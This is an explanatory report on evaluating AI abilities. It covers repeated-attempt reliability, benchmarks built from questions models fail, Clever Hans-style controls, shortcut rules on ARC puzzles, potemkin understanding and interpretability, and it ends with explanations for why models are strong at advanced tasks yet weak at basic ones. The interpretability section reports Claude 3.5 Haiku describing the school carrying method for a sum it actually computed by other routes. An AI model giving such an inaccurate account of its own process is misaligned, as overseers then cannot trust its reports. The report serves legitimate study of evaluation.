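The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the family measure. If their errors had been independent across the 16 attempts, that average would have been about 60%. (The 88.5% in the earlier example is for four attempts, so it is not the right comparison.) The models were much steadier than their error rates alone would suggest because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

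Most of that concentration is within single questions. A model that fails a question tends to fail it again, but is only slightly more likely than usual to fail a near-copy of it. If success on one question in a family were independent of success on the other three, the top five models' actual pass^4 scores would give a family score of about 83%, close to the observed 85.8%. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions.

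Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of the underlying ability, since nearly all of them got at least one answer right in practically every family. That is a very low bar, because a model needs only one correct answer in 16 attempts across four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that some failures do reflect a missing ability. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so nearly all its errors were on questions that it got wrong almost every time. It can count and follow an arrow, because otherwise it would fail the neighbouring questions too. The missing ability must be narrower, perhaps the ability to separate objects that overlap in one particular arrangement. Other models were less consistent. Averaged over all 18, about half the shortfall on the family measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half from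 questions that it got right only some of the time.

More reasoning time reduced the erratic errors. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was the same 97.9%, but its family score was 74.3%. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting, and a company that lowers the effort to save money may lose much of the reliability reported in the published results.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Weak models made most of the errors, so the 73% applies more to them than to strong models. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite together produced a third of the errors, and GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 1%. Astra's family score was 90.2% on vision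 and 88.9% on reasoning and language. These scores are practically the same, given that reasoning and language had only 18 families, so vision is no longer a clear weak point for Astra on this test.

### How reliable are people?

Four people answered each seed question with only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad, usually in about a minute. They were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final test, lower than the single-attempt score of every model in the top 12. Even that figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved. People were right 80.3% of the time on all the candidate seeds.

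Nobody measured how people would do on the family measure. If they answered each question correctly 90.8% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. They would probably do better, since people's errors also tend to cluster, but there is no reason to assume they would come close to 100%. The gap between a model's best and worst behaviour on this test therefore does not show that people are more reliable.

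People did not take the variants either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 attempts, compared with 11 errors on the other three questions combined. The variant passed a manual check for clarity and a correct answer key. Models may well have trouble with something in it that people see easily, but it could also be a harder question for everyone. Testing it on four people would have helped show which explanation is right.

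### Questions chosen because models fail them

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and kept a variant only if it caused a failure among those five models and two newer ones. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The test is good at finding weaknesses, but because its questions were not drawn at random from everyday life, it does not measure how often models fail at elementary tasks in general.

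An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose someone writes 1,000 simple questions. Models fail each of 950 questions once in a thousand attempts and each of the other 50 once in ten, so the overall failure rate is 0.6%. Five models try each question four times, and the author keeps every question that a model failed at least once. That leaves about 19 of the 950 easier questions and 44 of the 50 harder ones. The failure rate on the remaining questions is 7%, nearly 12 times the original rate. To work backwards from 7% to 0.6%, a reader would need to know how many questions the author discarded and how models did on them.

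The same rule applies at the other end of the scale, in Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, describes the exam's 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. The exam's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly, which is why the first scores in early 2025 were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). Those scores did not measure how much academic knowledge the models lacked, just as errors on the First Exam do not measure how often models miscount mugs.

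A test built from questions that models failed can still compare models, provided the selection treats them alike. Of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so those 16 were not used in the original screening for failures. However, answers from tested models did influence the later audit of the questions and the choice of which variant to drop from each family. The original screening may also have been uneven, because it used three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share some weaknesses with older models from the same company, the questions are more likely to target the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than those of OpenAI's. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead, but the screening results alone are not enough to determine how much.

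## Does the system reach its right answers by the ability being tested?

A high score can hold up on new questions and repeated trials even when it comes from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

### What Clever Hans was doing

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to do sums, read a clock and recognize playing cards. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans also succeeded when the trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

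Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight, involuntary changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping, and he could detect them in Pfungst even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

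| Condition | If Hans calculates | If Hans reads faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer asks | Right | Right | Right |
| Someone else who knows the answer asks | Right | Right | Right |
| Questioner does not know the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hans cannot see the questioner's face | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A result favours one explanation over another only if the two predict it with different probabilities:

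strength of evidence = P(result | ability) ÷ P(result | rival explanation)

In the first two rows this ratio is about 1, so a thousand more correct sums would have given the inquiry almost no evidence. Pfungst named a rival explanation and found a control condition, a condition in which that explanation predicted a different answer.

A control tests only the alternative explanation it was designed for. In a 2007 experiment, babies reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down, and the researchers' controls seemed to rule out simpler explanations. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both, the babies showed no preference. The first group replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference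 for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely challenge each other's tests in this way.

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. For example, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model could answer "the roof" because texts mention repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. In a 2021 control described in Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense, so that common sense could not help. RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80% on the real test in some cases, still got at least 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. Word associations could therefore account for at least 10 of the 30 points by which it beat guessing. The rest could reflect common sense or a shortcut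 that the altered sentences had removed.

### Right grids and unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in how AI models solve ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked three reasoning models for the finished grid and the rule behind it. They sorted the rules into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. For people, they used rules from an earlier study.

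| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns cover correct grids only. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle enclosing it). This gave the right answer on every grid in that puzzle because covered shapes have cells missing, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top.

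The human figure of 91.1% excludes nearly a fifth of people's rules, which were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those used the intended concept, the figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received each colour as a digit. Gemini's rule for one puzzle sorted shapes by these digits, which a person looking at colours could not have done. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they received digits too.

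Beger and colleagues also ran a small control on a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". This change should not affect a solver that reasons about shapes. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Accuracy may also have fallen just because rows of punctuation are harder for the model to process. Reassigning the digits among the colours would be a cleaner control, because the grids would still use familiar characters.

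When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

These results depend on the models' own statements. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation, which may not draw on the process that produced the answer. In the ConceptARC study, the models gave the rule and the grid in one reply, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

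Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of cases. Wrong grids are more informative for this check, because few rules lead to any particular wrong grid, while many lead to the right one. For o3, the rule and the grid matched in 98.1% of text puzzles. Even if every mismatch was on a wrong grid, roughly nine in ten of its wrong grids still followed from the rule it gave. This is good evidence that the stated rules were connected to how the model produced its grids. But a rule describes only one attempt, and the model's rules often varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

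Another approach is to ignore the model's explanation of its rule and test the rule on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so it clearly found a general rule for some puzzles. For many others, it may have had a rule that worked only on some grids. Errors in applying a correct rule would also lower the 23% figure, since a model that applies the right rule correctly 95% of the time will get all ten grids right only 60% of the time.

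### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. For example, a student who can define a haiku can usually recognize one, and a student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly.

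More formally, let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as valid and 0 if they do not. Let f* be the correct interpretation and Fₕ the set of all interpretations that people hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in Fₕ,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in Fₕ. A model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person does, answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Russian villages that were supposedly façades.

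"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at writing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper reports a 55% failure rate for recognizing examples, but it doubles the errors on this task so that random guessing would give a rate of 100%. Without the doubling, the error rate is about 28%.

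A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions without being able to use them, and that the study did not test people. It also objects to the study's doubling of a rate, but wrongly halves all three rates when only one had been doubled. The missing human baseline is the most serious problem, because the study's argument assumes that a person who defines "Pareto optimality" correctly can also apply it, which is probably untrue of some economics students.

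In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) contrast language models with people. In people, explaining a concept and using it normally go together, so failure at one casts doubt on the other. A language model has many mechanisms working in parallel, and a worse one can override a sound one on a particular question. If so, a model's failure to use a concept does not show that it gave the correct definition without understanding it.

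The models also sometimes rejected their own examples. Halving the doubled scores, as before, gives a self-disagreement rate of 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model had five tasks besides producing the output grid: write a program for the rule, judge five examples, invent one, repair one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The five models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tasks for only 21% to 58%.

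Some of that drop is expected, because a system is less likely to pass all five tasks than to pass one. To measure the rest, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when it tried a single task five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared through repetition alone.

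According to the paper, models also frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the results are better evidence of unreliability than of a lack of real understanding. On ARC-AGI-1, when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A correct program and a wrong answer will disagree almost by definition. Each task also ran in a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again.

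*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language test, separates knowledge from application more directly by putting the necessary knowledge in the prompt. With that help, seven of eight models scored between 83% and 100% on questions where the knowledge was moderately hard to apply. Where it was harder to apply, the eight models scored between 63% and 94%, and also telling them how to apply it raised every model's score by 3 to 15 points. Some errors therefore come from failing to apply knowledge the model has.

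### Learning from mistakes

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different questions. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 sums right, but one misses the 20 that require the most carrying, while the other misses 20 whose answers rarely appear in print. We would expect the first pattern from a system that calculates but sometimes makes mistakes, and the second from one that relies on familiar text.

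In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The decoding steps are identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

Researchers can also measure how far two systems miss the same questions:

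κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. Cohen's κ measures agreement relative to this chance level. On a 100-question test, κ is 1 if they miss the same 20 questions, and −0.25 if they miss entirely different ones and so agree on 60%. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure in 2020 and found that image classifiers made errors much like each other's but only slightly more like people's than expected by chance. A high κ is weaker evidence that two systems work the same way than a low κ is that they work differently, because systems that work quite differently can both fail on a blurred picture.

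Errors within a single answer can also show how a system reached it. People add long numbers from the units column leftwards, because each column may need a carry from the one before. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked errors in each digit as small language models learned addition, and found that they learned the digits from left to right. Larger models did the same. A model that gets the thousands right while still getting the units wrong cannot be following the school method. Checking the intermediate steps of correct answers can also show how a system reached them. Ananya describes a study of multiplication by GPT-3, GPT-4 and similar models in which some final answers were right although the steps were completely wrong.

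These methods apply to any test with item-level results, as the false alarms on the n-back task in CogBattery showed, but they require evaluators to publish more than a total score.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model, found the features that were active during the sum, and suppressed some of them to see how the answer changed.

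The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total. The other worked like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is correct but is not the method it had used.

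The model could still add, and was not just recalling "36 + 59 = 95". Lindsey and colleagues found that it used the same table when nobody had asked for a sum, for example to infer a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The trace matters more for predicting how far the ability extends. The school method works for numbers of any length, but the two routes found here are not guaranteed to.

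Queloz and Beckmann cite a case from 2026 in which Feucht and colleagues identified an addition circuit of only 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with several hundred thousand neurons. A circuit that small allows a precise test, because disabling those neurons should damage addition much more than other abilities.

Finding information inside a model is easier than showing that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the steps of column addition. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in column i and cᵢ is the carry coming in, then

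rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

The digit to write down is the remainder when rᵢ is divided by 10, and the next carry is the whole number of tens in rᵢ. For 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens then add up to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the carry and the digit from the model's internal activity. They note that a successful probe shows that the carry can be recovered from this activity, but not that the model relies on it.

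The same caution applies to the ConceptARC puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represented puzzles more similarly when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. At the layer where this was clearest, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73% of the time. The figure was 64.5% when puzzles were grouped by concept, and chance is 50%. The researchers call this evidence correlational and suggest altering the representations to see whether the model's answers change, which would be an internal version of Pfungst's experiment.

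Interpretability cannot yet replace tests of behaviour. Outsiders usually have no access to the internals of leading commercial models, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Mitchell's checklist

Mitchell draws six principles for testing AI systems from research on babies and animals.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
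| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits | A monkey's "smile" is a sign of terror, and fluent text can mislead in the same way |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls | Different strategies can produce the same behaviour |
| Vary the questions | A real ability should survive changes that do not matter to people |
| Investigate the mechanism | How a system gets an answer affects where else it will succeed |
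| Separate performance from competence | A score can overstate an ability or understate it |
| Study failures and publish negative results | Errors give clues to the process, and journals tend to neglect disappointing findings |

The second principle is probably the easiest for evaluators to adopt. A control often requires only a second version of an existing test, as with the nonsense sentences and the swapped symbols, and it works on models whose internals are secret.

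### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

Many users would say that the process doesn't matter, and they are right when the test covers the conditions of use. If a company tests a system on a large random sample of the invoices it will process, and the kind of invoices stays the same, the error rate will carry over to actual use whether or not the system understands invoices. The process also matters less when something else checks every answer, as Lean does with each step of a formal proof.

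The argument fails when conditions change. Suppose that a shortcut gives the right answer in 99% of cases where some cue is reliable and in 20% of cases where it is not. If q is the share of cases with a reliable cue,

accuracy = 0.99 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

| | Reliable cue | Model with the shortcut | Model that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 95% of cases | 95% | 95% |
| In use, unchanged | 95% of cases | 95% | 95% |
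| In use, changed | 50% of cases | 60% | 95% |

A model that uses the ability being tested and one that relies on a shortcut can get the same score. Queloz and Beckmann mention a program that relied on actors' names to judge whether text was positive or negative. Such a program could do well on reviews of existing films but misjudge reviews of a bad film with a popular cast. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, had an extreme form of the same weakness, because he could answer correctly only for people who knew the answer.

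Someone using a system often cannot tell whether conditions have changed. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95% on a diagnostic test, but the doctor is asking because this case is unusual. The model's record on similar cases would help, but the doctor can't tell which cases are similar without knowing what the disease is. Evaluators can partly address this in advance by writing test cases in which the most common cue points to the wrong disease. If the model still gets those right, the doctor has better reason to trust it than if it had gotten another thousand ordinary cases right.

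## Why can a system have advanced abilities without the basic ones?

Researchers give five main explanations for the mismatch: the training data, the system's design, the rewards used in training, how the system learned to produce expert answers, and the use of "basic" to mean basic for humans. Several of these can be true at once, and different gaps may have different causes. The explanations differ on what would close a gap, particularly on whether a larger model would.

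### What people leave out of text

A language model learns mostly from what people have written, and people rarely write down what every reader already knows. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in a very large collection of text and found "murdered" far more often than "inhaled". They called this reporting bias. People also tend to write down the results of their thinking and leave out the thinking itself. A published proof, for example, seldom mentions the approaches its author tried and abandoned.

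In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) build a general account of jaggedness on this idea. They use "dark matter" to mean brain functions that influence behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone. They list six areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation for an observation), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

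In one illustration, researchers gave GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten tries each to write a web page with three chess positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but none did the whole task reliably, usually because the positions were invalid. In one position, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. In separate sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not switch to a better strategy even after repeated feedback.

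Their remedy is to train models on the process as well as the result. Brain activity produces text, which models already learn from, and also other behaviour that they mostly do not, such as eye movements. Mineault and colleagues propose three new kinds of training data:

- estimates of people's hidden mental states, which researchers would get by fitting cognitive models to large behavioural experiments
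- recordings of eye and mouse movements, and of people thinking aloud as they work
- brain recordings of people doing tasks that rely heavily on the six areas

They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to go further. They based that number on the size of datasets that many neuroscientists have reused, not on an estimate of how much data a language model would need.

Mineault and colleagues also argue that developers overlook these abilities because they do not test for them. They had GPT-5.2 sort 37 benchmarks from three companies' model launches into three tiers of ability, and it put nearly all of them in the middle tier. But the lowest tier consists of abilities that AI research has "rarely explored", so it is partly true by definition that few benchmarks test them. The top tier, for abilities that AI has mastered, includes visual perception, which is hard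 to reconcile with leading models' poor results on *BabyVision*.

If missing data is the cause, an ability should stay weak until someone supplies the data. Cognitive flexibility fits poorly with the dark-matter version of this claim. In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues still cited the ARC puzzles as evidence that models struggle with unknown rules, but in September GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, presumably without any brain recordings. The broader claim could still be true, because OpenAI may have trained the model on many practice games. It is also hard to refute while companies keep their training data secret.

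The Yale Review essay attributes the gap to a difference in how people and language models learn. People have bodies and drives, and they constantly act on the world to see what happens, while a language model passively predicts the next word. This may explain why models do so poorly on questions about hidden objects or tight parking spaces. This explanation fits less well with models that now learn an unfamiliar game by experimenting with it.

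### What the design limits

A system's design can also keep it from receiving information that a basic task requires. Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens (words or word fragments) and replaces each token with a number. The word "strawberry" may become two or three numbers that do not show its letters, so to count the r's, the model must have separately learned how those tokens are spelled. Typing the word with spaces between the letters gives each letter its own token, so the model no longer needs to have learned the spelling.

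Similarly, a component called a vision encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model then processes much like words. If the lists are too coarse to record which way a clock hand points, later reasoning cannot recover the direction. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues favour a design explanation for visual weaknesses. They speculate that models lack anything like the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps animals map their surroundings, but they also mention too little visual training data as an alternative explanation.

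If coarse codes explain a model's wrong answer about a picture, the information it needed should be missing from its internal activity. For simple properties, researchers have mostly found that the information is there. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that had trouble listing the coordinates of points in a chart. Probes of the models' internal activity recovered the positions with 100% accuracy from the vision encoders, but less accurately from the language part of the models.

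In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models encode the right visual evidence when they answer wrongly. They asked two small open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. In one example, a traffic light is red but the model answers "green". They used a probe to check whether the patches covering the object favoured the correct word over its competitors, and found the right evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

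A probe can also find evidence that is not there. To allow for this, the researchers ran it again after making the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it. A good probe should then report no evidence much more often. This gives a lower bound:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share with no evidence found in the original) ÷ (share with no evidence found after blurring)

The bound was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The researchers also increased the models' attention to the part of the picture that showed the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

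Other studies support this. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) traces failures in six models to the path between the vision encoder and the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pictures that conflict with what a model has learned to expect, such as a blue banana. How strongly a model encoded the odd colour barely predicted whether it would answer correctly. Given one success and one failure, encoding strength identified the success 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

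An apparent gap in basic abilities may sometimes come only from a preference for certain answers. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if correcting for this preference closes the gap, the gap was not evidence of a deeper failure.

Coarse codes are therefore a poor explanation of mistakes about colours and simple shapes. They could still explain mistakes about fine detail, since judging whether two more books would fit on a shelf takes more information than telling that a light is red. If a model encodes information but doesn't use it, training could fix that, which is consistent with Gemini models catching up on picture algebra.

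The design explanation is strongest for lasting memory, because making a model larger does not help it remember earlier sessions if its weights are fixed and it has no notes.

### What developers can grade

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. This works very well for mathematics and programming, because a program can check a numerical answer or run the code. It is much harder to write a program that detects whether a joke was tactless.

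In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Andrej Karpathy attributes jaggedness largely to this difference. He describes models as "spiking" in ability near the areas that a program can check. In a later talk, quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program and yet told him to walk to a car wash, where he would need his car.

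Developers also choose which exercises to train a model on. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says he thinks researchers take inspiration from the tests on which they want a new model to look good, probably without meaning to. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and he thinks a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

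*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu, 2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Training changes a model's weights by a certain total amount, and those changes benefit some abilities more than others. Shu proves that, within this framework, if the changes stay concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven by at least a certain amount. A larger model trained on the same narrow objective won't necessarily have more even abilities, but adding an objective aimed at a neglected ability can improve it. Real models may not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

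This explanation predicts that gaps will close where developers start to train and test an ability, and stay open elsewhere. This prediction has been fairly accurate. Scores on ClockBench rose sharply in the year after the test appeared. SimpleBench has over 200 written questions that rely on common sense or contain a trick, and nine people averaged 83.7% on it. By November 2026 its makers had crossed out their claim that people outperform every model.

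However, a general improvement in models would also have raised these scores. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing improvement on a popular test, such as reading clocks, with improvement on a similar but neglected one, such as reading pressure gauges. If only clock reading had improved, targeted training would be the likely cause.

### Expert answers by another route

People generally learn basic skills first and build advanced ones on them. A model that learns from experts' finished work need not learn them in that order. Bhatia (2026) shows this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, using a model small enough that its whole training is known.

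The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until all the tiles are in order. Bhatia invented a 17-symbol language to describe it, with one symbol for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, then lists the tiles to move, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. Bhatia picked a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm (the teacher), and trained a small language model to predict the next symbol in these sentences.

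| Starting board | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| 3,000 new random boards | Solves 2,998, nearly always with exactly the teacher's moves |
| A board one move from the solution | Plays a few moves, then tries to move a tile that cannot move |
| A board that is already solved | Plays a few moves, then tries to move a tile that cannot move |

The model had not memorized its answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and a million is less than one in ten million of them. On the easy boards, it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so those errors did not come from uncertainty between moves.

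Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will most likely include none. The model therefore saw plenty of hard starting boards and practically no easy ones.

Yet the model had, in a sense, seen the easiest board a million times, because every solution in its training data passes through a position one move from the end. It finishes nearly all its own solutions correctly from there and fails only when the puzzle starts at that position. A person who understands the puzzle compares the board with the goal, so how the tiles got there doesn't matter. The model apparently learned how the teacher's sequences continue, which gives the same moves as understanding the goal on all but a tiny fraction of boards.

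The 15-puzzle therefore also supports the training-data explanation. The training data left out easy starting boards, so a method that fails on them could look perfect. Adding such boards should fix this failure, but the model could have others wherever the data still does not separate the teacher's habits from the rules of the game.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) measured how much of a basic skill a network acquires when it trains only on an advanced one. The task is artificial, and each board has weights in five slots. The basic skill is adding up the weights in each slot. The advanced skill is predicting what kind of board comes next, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on a hidden switch that earlier boards turn on or off. Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction alone, then used probes to look for the five totals in the networks.

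The probes read the total for slot 1 with 97–98% accuracy, but the totals for the other four slots with only 5–10%. The networks had learned the part of the basic skill that the advanced one needed and little of the rest. Their predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by 0.25, as bad as having the switch in the wrong position. They also tended to misjudge boards whose slot-1 total was close to a cutoff.

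Giving the networks the exact totals reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, so an incomplete basic skill is only part of the explanation, even in this task. Tsiokos leaves open whether the same thing happens in larger systems.

If large models also reach advanced answers by another route, those that are good at an advanced ability won't necessarily be good at the basic abilities that support it in people. Li and colleagues found that, across 230 models, scores on later-developing abilities did not correlate with scores on the earlier abilities that support them in people. This finding is less secure because some of the published scores for two abilities appear to have been mixed up. Models' scores on ordinary text benchmarks, however, do correlate strongly with each other.

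### Basic for people

The remaining explanation is that the abilities on the "basic" list have little in common except that people find them easy. Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that evolution produced this ease. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built the abilities they needed into the large sensory and motor parts of the brain. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are so good at seeing and walking that we do not notice how difficult they are, but algebra feels hard because we have not had time to evolve a talent for it.

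On this view, seeing need not be easier than algebra for a machine. Machines lack the evolutionary history that makes seeing easy for people, and the effort a person puts into a task is a poor measure of how much computation the task requires.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. A fair test would need a representative sample of tasks, but researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out is bound to make human and machine difficulty look like opposites. The negative correlation in Humanity's First Exam has a similar weakness.

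The essay also argues that Moravec's paradox doesn't predict anything. Recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of a hard problem for computers until performance improved sharply around 2012. Most of the necessary ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked suitable hardware. Moravec thought reasoning was fairly easy for machines, but it turned out to be brittle outside closed worlds such as chess.

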